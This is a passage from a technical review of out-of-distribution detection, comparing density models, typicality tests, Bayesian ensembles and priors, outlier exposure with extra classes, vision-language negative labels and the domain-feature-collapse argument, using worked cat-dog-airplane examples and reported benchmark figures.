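| towards −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Someone who knows only the inputs around zero cannot tell which column applies, and the exact density is the only choice that works equally well in both. The example therefore shows that p(x) and the best possible score are different quantities, and that the difference depends on where the unknown inputs are. It does not show that one should prefer bad density models.

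### Better models of the data, worse detectors

Li and colleagues looked for the same conflict in larger models. They fitted the density model behind the Mahalanobis score to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then replaced its measured covariance step by step with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. With each step, the model described the known features less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD improved.

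They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fit CelebA worst were also poor detectors, so improving the fit helped at first, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit continued to improve.

The third test used the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues scored each image by the diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes noise from the image and which approximates a bound on the image's log density. Detection was decent on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had not trained on them. A generator can evidently apply what it has learned about edges and surfaces to unfamiliar pictures, much as the flows seem to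 have learned pixel statistics that images of house numbers share.

These tests show that a better fit does not always improve detection, but each covers only a few pairs of datasets. The identity matrix, for example, may work well on ImageNet-OOD but not on another dataset.

In another example from Li and colleagues, a dataset contains a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, and cats and dogs are equally common. An exact density model assigns each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so an ordinary poodle counts as more unusual than an ordinary Siamese. This distinction is useless for finding airplanes. They conclude that the density should describe a coarser representation of the image, one that retains only the differences that matter for the task. A classifier's features are such a representation, but the known labels determine which differences they retain.

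### Typical instead of probable

One reply to the reversal on house numbers is that a detector should not look for the highest density at all. In a standard Gaussian distribution with d dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but almost every sample lies at a distance of about √d from it. A sample at the origin would be extraordinary. Eric Nalisnick and others proposed in 2019 to test whether an input is typical, meaning that its log density is close to the average for known inputs. For a single input, the condition is

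$$\left|\log p(x)+H(p)\right|\le\epsilon$$

where H(p) is the entropy, which equals the average of −log p(x), and ε sets the tolerance. House numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension are far from the CIFAR-10 average of 3.464, so the test can reject them for being too probable.

Testing for typicality fixes the best-known failure, but an airplane image whose log density is average still passes the test. Lowering an image's contrast raises its density without changing what it shows, so contrast alone can move an image into or out of the typical range. Typicality also depends on the coordinates used to represent the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a suitable transformation makes the density of known inputs constant, which makes every input perfectly typical.

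Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which property one measures. In a standard Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, the length of a sample is almost always within a few units of 100, and the average of its coordinates is almost always within a few hundredths of 0. The origin has length 0 and average 0, so it is atypical by length but typical by average. A point whose coordinates are all 1 has length 100 and average 1, so it is typical by length but atypical by average. The log density of this Gaussian depends only on length, so the test above uses length, but this follows from the density, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

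*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends a theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that applies to any single score. If many different inputs share the same score, one can shift probability among them without changing the distribution of scores. No threshold on the score can then distinguish the new distribution of inputs from the known one. In the Gaussian example, points at the usual distances from the origin, but all in one direction, would pass a typicality test exactly as often as known inputs do.

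Jaziri and colleagues therefore record several statistics while a diffusion model removes noise from an image, and they report detection that matches or exceeds that of leading methods. The statistics can also distinguish between kinds of OOD input, which single scores did poorly in their tests. Using more statistics leaves fewer distributions undetected, but the theorem's reasoning still applies if different images can have the same values for all of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether the undetected distributions resemble images a camera would record.

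### Classifiers that disagree

The second proposal uses labels again but trains several classifiers instead of one. In the example with wings, three classifiers with different weights w on wings had equal loss on cats and dogs but gave very different outputs for the pointed airplane. Their disagreement shows that these outputs were arbitrary, which nobody could have known from training only one of them.

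Bayesian inference extends this idea to all possible weights. It multiplies a prior distribution p(θ) over the weights θ by the probability of the training labels under each set of weights, then normalises the result. This gives the posterior, which assigns more probability to classifiers that fit the data. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers often train a few networks from different random starting points and average their outputs, which is called a deep ensemble.

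The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}\!\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\right)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,\theta))\right]+I(y;\theta)$$

Here 𝓗 is the entropy, which for two labels runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even split. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the average uncertainty of the individual classifiers, which comes from the data. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the classifiers disagree and comes from not knowing which one is right. The table applies the formula to the three classifiers, weighted equally.

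| Input | Probabilities of "cat" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 99.3%, 99.3%, 99.3% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ambiguous pet | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pointed airplane | 99.3%, 50%, 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Blunt airplane | 50%, 0.7%, less than 0.1% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The epistemic part of the uncertainty separates the ambiguous pet from the pointed airplane, which the total does not, and it also picks out the blunt airplane. This answers the complaint that uncertainty scores do not distinguish an unclear label from an unknown class.

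The success depends on the three hand-picked values of w. Suppose instead that the prior for w is a Gaussian around zero, independent of the other weights. No cat or dog has wings, so the training data carry no information about w, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Priors with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1 therefore fit the cats and dogs equally well. With a standard deviation of 5, plausible classifiers give the pointed airplane a probability of "cat" anywhere from 0.7% to almost 100%. With 0.1, nearly all of them give it between 99.2% and 99.5%, so they barely disagree.

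### Uncertainty chosen in advance

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, show that this dependence on the prior is general. They begin with a thought experiment in which there are only two possible functions, which differ at every input. A little data is enough to decide between them, and then no uncertainty remains anywhere, even at inputs unlike any in the data.

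For a less artificial case they use Gaussian processes, which allow exact Bayesian inference. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. After training on inputs X, the variance of the function at a new input x* is

$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k(x_*,X)\left[K+\sigma_n^2 I\right]^{-1}k(X,x_*)$$

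where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs and σ_n² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The labels themselves do not appear. Once someone has chosen the kernel and the noise level, the training inputs alone determine how uncertain the model is about an airplane.

One noise-free observation at x = 1 is enough to compare kernels. The common RBF kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²), gives nearby inputs similar function values, with the length-scale l setting how near they must be. The kernel xx′ allows only straight lines through the origin.

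| New input | Variance, RBF with l = 1 | Variance, RBF with l = 10 | Variance, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0 |

Correctly applying Bayes' rule to the three models gives different levels of uncertainty at an input of 3. The first model's prediction is almost entirely uncertain, the second's is nearly certain, and the third's is completely certain because the model is a line through the origin and one point fixes its slope.

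Henning and colleagues ran the same comparison on two clusters of points in the plane. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide network of ReLU units, the standard kind, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. Sampling the weights of ReLU networks of ordinary size gave a similar pattern, so the infinite width did not cause it. These problems were low-dimensional, and results might differ for photographs, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that Bayesian networks inherently detect unfamiliar inputs.

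Henning and colleagues also explain why the RBF kernel works. Its variance starts at the same value everywhere, and each training point reduces it nearby. This closely resembles a standard way of estimating p(x) by placing a small bump on every training example, so modelling the inputs and modelling the uncertainty about the model are nearly the same in this case. The Bayesian detector then shares a weakness of density estimation, since distances between inputs, like densities, depend on the coordinates used.

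### More known data, less disagreement

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, they argue, the posterior collapses onto a single classifier and no disagreement remains. A photograph of an airplane would still be OOD, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OOD.

To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over the layer's weights with a Gaussian (the Laplace approximation). As they added training data from the three classes, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights.

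As an invented example, suppose that after the cat-dog network is trained on 100 photographs, the difference between an airplane's two logits has a posterior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. Averaging over the posterior gives "cat" a probability of about 87%, low enough to raise suspicion. The standard deviation falls roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so after 10,000 photographs it is 0.4. The average is then 99.3%, the same to one decimal place as the probability from a single classifier with a difference of 5. The extra data have removed the Bayesian detector's advantage, but have not made it worse than the ordinary one.

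This collapse occurs, however, only if the known data carry information about every weight that matters for the airplane. In the example with wings, they carry none about w, so adding more cats and dogs leaves its posterior as wide as its prior. With an RBF kernel and l = 1, a million further observations at x = 1 would leave the variance at x = 3 at 0.98. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest where the network represents airplanes with features that also vary among pets, as in their experiment with fixed features. More photographs of pets then reduce the classifier's uncertainty about how to use those features, including on airplanes.

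### Priors as assumptions

A Bayesian can accept most of this. No method can infer what lies outside the known data without assumptions, and a prior at least makes them explicit. On this view, a bad result with ReLU networks is evidence against a particular prior, and the remedy is to choose a better prior.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give this reply some support in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They point out that the architecture and the prior over weights together imply a prior over functions, which for some networks is a useful one. Wide networks with cosine units, or with units that respond to distance from a centre, have kernels much like the RBF kernel. An engineer can therefore choose a network that is uncertain far from its training data.

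Van Amersfoort and colleagues pursue the same aim using a single network without a posterior. Their network measures how far an input's features are from the centre of each class, and a penalty during training keeps those features responsive to changes in the input. If the penalty works, an airplane with wings should not get the same feature vector as a cat. They assume that any large enough change in the input matters, which is true of an abnormal medical reading but not of the temperature of a distant planet.

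*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes networks that express uncertainty by assigning belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. This gives a range of probabilities for each class, and a wide range indicates epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal reports better OOD detection than with traditional approaches. But the set "cat or dog" still excludes airplanes, and training only on cats and dogs does not ensure that the range widens when the network is shown an airplane.

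D'Angelo and Henning also see a drawback in priors that favour uncertainty away from the training data. A classifier generalises well when its prior lets it make confident predictions about unseen inputs, but that confidence can extend to inputs it should reject. If no cat in the training set wore a red collar, a network that becomes less certain with every new feature will be less certain about a cat that wears one. For the network to be uncertain about wings but not about collars, its prior must already contain some information about which new features indicate a new class.

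## The view that a detector must be shown examples of the unknown

The most direct way to teach a network which new features indicate a new class is to show it things that are neither cats nor dogs. Ordinary training leaves such things, including airplanes, out of the loss. An engineer can collect pictures of some of them, called outliers, and add a term to the loss for them. Nobody can collect pictures of everything, so the approach depends on how well training on these outliers carries over to other kinds of unknown objects.

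### Two ways to put outliers into the loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier to be uncertain about outliers. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ID}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log f_c(x')\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on known classes. Q is the distribution of the outliers, K is the number of known classes, and λ sets how much the outliers count (0.5 in the image experiments). The second term, the outlier term, is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability. If a cat-dog network labels an outlier image of a ship "cat" with 99.3% confidence, the ship adds about 2.5 to this term, whereas an even split would add only 0.69. So two classifiers that agree on every pet but differ on ships no longer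 have the same loss.

The other common method adds an output for "other", gives every outlier that label, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on K+1 classes. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct the mismatch they criticise, but doubt that anyone can usually choose representative examples for the extra class.

### Ships and cups

Suppose the "other" class of a cat-dog network contains only ships and cups, and the network can use four features. Every cat and dog in the training set has fur, so fur does not help to tell them apart. But no ship or cup has fur, so the extra class makes it useful. Considering only the choice between "other" and the two known classes, training could arrive at

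$$p(\text{other}\mid x)=\sigma(5-10\,x_{\text{fur}})$$

This rule lies in the direction of the widest margin, which gradient descent tends towards. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the training classes and four new objects.

| Object | Pointed shape | Long muzzle | Fur | Wings | Probability of "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (training) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Dog (training) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7% |
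| Ship (training) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Cup (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Airplane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99.3% |
| Wolf | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Flying fox | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Hairless cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% |

The network never trained on an airplane, but it now rejects the airplane because it has no fur. No training image has wings, so the weight on wings keeps its initial value, here zero, and the network accepts the flying fox. It also accepts the wolf, whose features match a dog's exactly. More photographs of ships and cups would change neither result. The network classifies the hairless cat, a known animal, as "other" because it lacks the feature that separated pets from ships.

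### The ratio that training estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what a network learns when it separates known images from outliers. With equal numbers of each and unlimited data, the lowest loss belongs to

$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where p is the density of known images and q_train is the density of the chosen outliers. D(x), the network's probability that an image is known, ranks images by p(x)/q_train(x). An ideal detector would use q, the density of the unknown images that arrive in use, instead of q_train. The two rankings are sure to agree only if the outliers follow the same distribution as those unknown images.

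Suppose a photograph of a wolf has a density of 0.001 among pets, which are the known class, 0.0000001 among ships and cups, and 0.1 among the unknown pictures that users upload. A network trained with ships and cups as outliers should give the photograph a 99.99% probability of being known. If the uploads were the outliers instead, the probability would be about 1%.

An airplane may have zero density both among pets and among ships and cups. D(x) is then zero divided by zero, and the network can give the airplane any output without changing its loss. The equal-loss argument therefore still applies to everything outside the enlarged training set. The network in the table rejected the airplane because of how it generalised from fur, although accepting it would have given the same loss.

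For this reason Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest outliers that cover the whole space of possible images. Uniform noise does this, but its density is constant, so a perfect discriminator trained on it ranks images just as a density model does. They add that learning to tell photographs from noise probably teaches a network little about photographs of other classes.

One of their experiments used a very narrow set of outliers, images of house numbers. They trained a single network to classify CIFAR-10 images and to act as a discriminator between those images and the house numbers. The discriminator recognised new house numbers with a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but on OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, its AUROC was 0.486, no better than guessing. Multiplying its output by the classifier's top label probability raised this to 0.824. Most of the useful signal on OpenImages therefore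 came from the classifier, which had trained on the labels of known classes.

### An even split or a label of its own

With unlimited data, Bitterwolf and colleagues show, outlier exposure gives each label the probability

$$p(\text{ID}\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,\text{ID})+\frac{1-p(\text{ID}\mid x)}{K}$$

This is the mixture that Meinke and Hein build from explicit density models. It gives a ship the same even split of probability as an ambiguous pet, so the maximum softmax probability cannot separate them. Adding an "other" class can, because its probability should be near 100% for the ship and near zero for the pet.

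Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with one-euro coins. A classifier has to name the country that issued each coin, but one side looks the same in every country. If the outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure teaches the network to assign equal probability to every country for both a poker chip and the common side of a coin. Outlier exposure therefore keeps the confusion between uncertain labels and unknown classes that Li and colleagues object to.

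The difference between outlier exposure and an extra class hardly matters on standard benchmarks. Across five combinations of known data and outliers, ordinary classifiers accepted an average of 60.8% of unseen images at the usual threshold. Outlier exposure reduced this to 19.5%, and an extra class to 19.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training the extra class but scoring each image by its highest probability for any known class. That score is low if the classifier either gives the extra class a high probability or spreads probability across the known classes, so it depends less on the choice of outliers.

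### How far the examples carry

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a network trained with outlier exposure learns general cues for unfamiliar inputs, which let it recognise unknowns beyond the outliers it has seen. They test this on datasets kept separate from the training outliers. Averaged over many such datasets, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers even became better at rejecting icons such as emojis, with its AUROC rising from 0.964 to 0.998. Outlier exposure also reduced the reversal seen in density models, raising the AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758 for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

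However, separate images can still belong to the same classes. In the CIFAR experiments, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web images from which researchers had selected CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of the same kinds of object presumably remained.

The creators of that collection later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages in their main experiments. The table gives the share of unseen images that their CIFAR-10 networks accepted at the usual threshold. The last column uses the probability of "other" alone.

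| Unseen images | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenImages photographs | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |

The gains are very large for images far from the known classes. For CIFAR-100, which is near OOD, outlier exposure helps only a little, and the extra class does worse than an ordinary classifier. With 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, outlier exposure accepted only 26.1% of CIFAR-100. The two experiments differ slightly in other ways, but Bitterwolf and colleagues also attribute the better results to the images' shared origin. When CIFAR-100 was the known dataset and CIFAR-10 the unseen one, OpenImages outliers made detection worse, raising the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted from 80.6% to 84.6% with outlier exposure and to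 93.9% with the extra class.

Another of their experiments comes close to the airplane example. The known classes were nine groups of animals from ImageNet, and the outliers were ImageNet's remaining classes. An ordinary classifier accepted 50.2% of aircraft, 73.2% of cars and 60.1% of flowers. Outlier exposure reduced these figures to 0.2%, less than 0.1% and 21.1%. The outliers included airliners, warplanes and many kinds of car, but hardly any flowers. Training on examples of aircraft evidently helps a great deal in rejecting aircraft, and the result for flowers suggests that outliers can also help with objects they scarcely cover.

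Li and colleagues tested a much smaller set. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The model correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but it failed on hamsters and mice. They then used a language model to measure how similar the class names were, and found that the extra class worked for unseen classes close to the training outliers. Hamsters and mice are closer to porcupines, one of the known classes.

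Defenders of this view can fairly object that two classes are too few to represent everything else. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of outlier classes from ten to 30 raised the precision-recall score from 78.5% to 85.1%. With 50 classes the score was 85.3%, and further classes barely improved it. More variety therefore helps, but the gains shrink when all the outliers come from the same collection.

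### Making outliers from known data

If nobody knows what the unknown will look like, another option is to generate outliers just beyond the known data. Vernekar and colleagues do this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They assume that the known images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. Some of their outliers are known images moved slightly off that surface. Others lie on the surface but near its edge, where known images become rare. They then train the classifier to put both kinds in an extra class.

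Vernekar and colleagues prefer an extra class to an even split of probability across the known classes, because a network that learns to be uncertain near the edge of the known data can become confident again farther away. They argue that with an extra class, the region labelled "other" can extend outward from the edge.

For a classifier of handwritten digits, their method recognised handwritten letters as unseen with an AUROC of 0.996. An earlier method, which also generated outliers but trained the classifier to split its probability evenly among the known classes for them, reached 0.930. The 0.996 is a strong result on simple images, where the autoencoder can model the known data fairly well. But the generated outliers contain no new information about airplanes or wolves. They reflect an assumption about where the known classes end, so if the autoencoder treats a wolf as an ordinary dog,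 the classifier probably won't put the wolf in the extra class.

Other attempts to create outliers have worked less well. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to images, but their classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unseen images. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, outliers from an image generator raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while a varied set of real images raised it to 0.972.

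### The cost to known classes

Training a network to be uncertain about many unfamiliar pictures can also make it uncertain about unusual pictures of known classes. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six unseen datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But it reduced accuracy on the known classes, by more than 10% under covariate shift.

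The hairless cat illustrates one possible cause. A network that relies on fur to separate pets from outliers will treat a cat as an outlier if a blurred photograph hides its fur. This is a serious problem for a system that should still recognise a cat in poor light.

Other measurements suggest that the loss of accuracy on ordinary images can be small. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy was 95.2% for the ordinary classifier, 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% with an extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy would barely change. Both results concern ordinary images of the known classes, so they don't answer the objection about changed appearances.

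Part of the loss that Li and colleagues measured may come from their choice of outliers. Two of their three tests of covariate shift, STL-10 and CINIC-10, include ImageNet photographs of CIFAR-10's classes, and the outliers also came from ImageNet. The network could have learned to associate traces of ImageNet photographs with outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn of a similar shortcut, in which a network separates known images from outliers by the method used to resize them. An association between ImageNet and outliers would not explain errors on the third test, which adds noise, blur and similar changes to CIFAR-10's own images.

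### Outliers for text

For text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as outliers. This raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.977 for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 0.616 to 0.893 for a classifier of movie reviews. The outliers worked much better when they were processed to resemble the known text. Without this processing, a network can separate the two by superficial cues that don't help it detect other unfamiliar text.

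Suitable text is not always available. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, mention translation from less widely spoken languages. They also give an example from audio, the detection of faults in industrial machines, where recordings of normal operation are plentiful but recordings of faults are rare. Their method can train with many outliers, a few or none. It computes a squared distance d² between a text and the known texts, and treats exp(−d²) as the probability that the text is known. A known text adds d² to the loss, while an outlier adds

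$$-\lambda\log\left(1-e^{-d^2}\right)$$

With λ = 1, an outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 adds about 2.35 to the loss, while one at a squared distance of 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore pulls known texts closer and pushes outliers away.

Some results for *AP-OOD* show how well a detector can work without training on outliers. Detectors were tested on a language model that summarises BBC news articles, to see whether they could recognise four other kinds of text, including CNN articles and online discussions. At the usual threshold, the best earlier method in the comparison accepted 27.8% of the unfamiliar texts on average, while *AP-OOD* accepted 4.7%. Both were trained only on known texts.

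Hofmann and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they combine a text's token vectors, the lists of numbers that represent its words or parts of words. Earlier detectors often averaged them. If a known text has the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot tell them apart. Poor detection therefore sometimes results from discarding useful information about the known data, rather than from a lack of outliers.

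### Unlabelled photographs from use

Instead of guessing what users will upload, an engineer can collect the uploads themselves. Most will show pets and a few will not, and nobody has to label them. If a share π of the uploads is unknown, and the known ones follow the same distribution as the training data, the density of an upload is

$$u(x)=(1-\pi)\,p(x)+\pi\,q(x)$$

A network that learns to separate training photographs from uploads estimates the ratio

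$$\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This ratio rises whenever q(x)/p(x) rises, so it ranks images in the same order as an ideal detector. If users upload images of wolves, those images are part of q.

The calculation assumes unlimited data. If 1% of 10,000 uploads are unknown, the network has only 100 unlabelled examples of them among 9,900 pets, and a large network can memorise the uploads without learning what makes those 100 different. The known uploads must also look like the training photographs. If many users photograph their cats at night, the network will learn to flag grainy cats along with airplanes. Uploads collected in June may also contain nothing like the unknown objects that arrive in July.

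Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a guarantee for learning with unlabelled test inputs in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their algorithm first fits a classifier h to the labelled training data. It then searches a fixed set of classifiers for one that gives the same labels as h on the training data but different labels on many of the test inputs. The algorithm rejects the test inputs that the two classifiers label differently, then repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

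In the airplane example, let the labels be "pet" and "not a pet". Every training photograph shows a pet, so h can label everything "pet". A classifier that labels airplanes "not a pet" matches h on all the training photographs but differs from it on the airplanes, so the algorithm rejects the airplanes. If the correct rule is among the permitted classifiers, the search cannot end while h is wrong about many accepted inputs, because the correct rule would differ from h on those inputs. Most new pets are still accepted because every classifier used to reject inputs matches h on the training pets.

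The guarantee bounds the share of test inputs that the algorithm accepts but mislabels, and the share of new known inputs that it rejects. With n training examples and n test inputs, both bounds shrink roughly as √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted classifiers are. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the test inputs.

The guarantee requires the permitted classifiers to include the correct rule, yet be limited enough for d to be much smaller than n. For large neural networks, d is usually so large that the bound is of no practical use. The algorithm must also search the permitted classifiers effectively and have the test inputs before it decides which to reject. The limit on rejected pets covers only pets like those in the training set, so the algorithm could reject every grainy cat without violating the guarantee.

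### Words and statements as examples

Models that connect images with text allow an engineer to describe the unknown without collecting pictures of it. CLIP, a well-known model of this kind, turns images and captions into vectors and can classify a photograph by finding the label whose vector is most similar. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jiang and colleagues add many words that are not known labels. They select these negative labels from a large vocabulary, preferring words whose vectors are far from those of the known labels. In its basic form, their score is

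$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}+\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{negative}}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}$$

where s_c(x) is the similarity between the image and label c, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. Suppose the exponential terms for an airplane are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". With only these two labels, "cat" gets 75%. If the negative label "airliner" adds a term of 36, the known labels' share of the total falls to 10%. If the list contains only "ship" and "cup", with terms of 4 and 2, the share is 40%.

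Preferring distant words reduces the risk of rejecting real pets, but it also makes "wolf" an unlikely choice because its meaning is close to "dog". The engineer supplies only the word, so the method relies on CLIP having learned what an airliner looks like from examples in its earlier training on images and captions.

The same problem arises for probes, small classifiers that use the internal activations of a language model. A probe that can answer only "true" or "false" has no suitable output for a statement about which the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore adds a third class, "neither", with statements about invented names as examples. Across 16 language models, it reports a signal for "neither" that is distinct from those for true and false statements. But invented names may play the same role as ships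 and cups. A probe could learn to recognise names that the model has never encountered, and still label as "true" a statement about a real town whose name the model has often processed while learning almost nothing about it.

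## Does training on known classes discard the information that detection needs?

Without examples of unknown classes, a detector has to rely on the features that ordinary training produces. If a cat-dog network gives an airplane the same score as a cat, there are three possible reasons. The features may contain nothing that separates the two, in which case no new score can help. They may contain a difference too faint for the usual scores to detect, in which case a more sensitive score might work. Or the difference may be clear but lie in one direction among hundreds, and because photographs of cats and dogs don't reveal which one, someone has to supply information about the unseen classes. Li and colleagues' three-class network, whose Mahalanobis score could hardly tell unseen dogs from cats, is compatible with all three.

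### A proof that compression removes it

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training discards the information that detection needs. They study classifiers whose training images all come from a single domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. They divide the content of an image into class features, x_y, which determine the label (here, the type of tissue), and domain features, x_d, which determine whether the image is a tissue slide at all.

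Their theorem concerns features z that minimise the information bottleneck loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y)$$

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity contains about another. The loss rewards the features z for information about the label y and penalises them for all information about the image x, with the constant β setting the balance. If class and domain features are independent, and z retains all the information the image contains about the label, then the loss is at its minimum only if I(x_d; z) = 0, which means that z contains no information about the domain features x_d.

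The proof compares the cost of different features. Because z is a function of the image, I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z), the average number of bits needed to record z. All features that retain the full label information have the same I(z; y), so the one with the smallest H(z) wins. This entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(z)=I(x_y;z)+I(x_d;z\mid x_y)\;\ge\; H(y)+I(x_d;z)$$

The first part is at least H(y), because z has to determine the label. The second part is at least I(x_d; z), because the two kinds of features are independent. A network can reach H(y) by recording only the label, so every bit about the domain adds to the loss. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the label takes one bit. If long and short fur were equally common in both animals, a network that also recorded fur length would need two bits, and minimising the loss would remove the bit for fur length.

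### Gaps between the proof and real networks

Ordinary cross-entropy does not penalise a network for retaining information. Yang and colleagues treat supervised training as a variation on the bottleneck loss, but they accept that real networks may compress only partly. Weight decay shrinks weights that get no gradient, which puts some pressure on the network to discard information, but much less than the theorem requires.

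For partial compression they use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess from incomplete information. If half the images are known and half come from a foreign domain, a detector's error rate e must satisfy

$$H_b(e)\ge 1-I$$

where H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, and I is the number of bits that the features reveal about whether an image is foreign. With 0.1 bits, every possible detector misjudges at least 31.6% of the images. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. The inequality helps only in one direction, however. A good detector proves that the features contain the information, but a bad one may simply have failed to use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their experiments do not directly measure whether I(x_d; z) is zero.

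The independence assumption also fails when a feature that separates known classes also helps detect unknown ones. In the flying fox example, wings separated two known classes and also helped detect the airplane. Similarly, Yang and colleagues expect little collapse in ImageNet because its classes span so many domains that it has almost no domain features in their sense. Class features alone can also reveal a foreign image. A network that tells tissues apart by the shape of their cells may produce unusual values for a handwritten digit, which has no cells.

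Another gap in the proof is that it measures what a network reveals by mutual information, which is an average over training images. In the three-feature example, no cat or dog has wings, so recording wings takes zero bits. A network that records only the label therefore has the same entropy and bottleneck loss as one that also records wings, but only the second can separate an airplane from a cat. The proof excludes such cases by considering only quantities that vary in training, and even for those it covers only the values that occur in training. Full compression would therefore leave the network's response to an airplane undetermined, just as equal cross-entropy does. The theorem proves that keeping domain information does not lower the training loss, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the information is inevitably lost.

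### Tissue slides and handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues showed how serious the problem can be in experiments on eleven single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and playing cards. For each dataset, they trained classifiers on about two thirds of the classes, then tested detectors on the remaining classes and on eight foreign datasets. Their FPR@95 figures, and all others in the rest of this section, follow OpenOOD's convention, so they give the share of known images rejected rather than the share of unseen images accepted.

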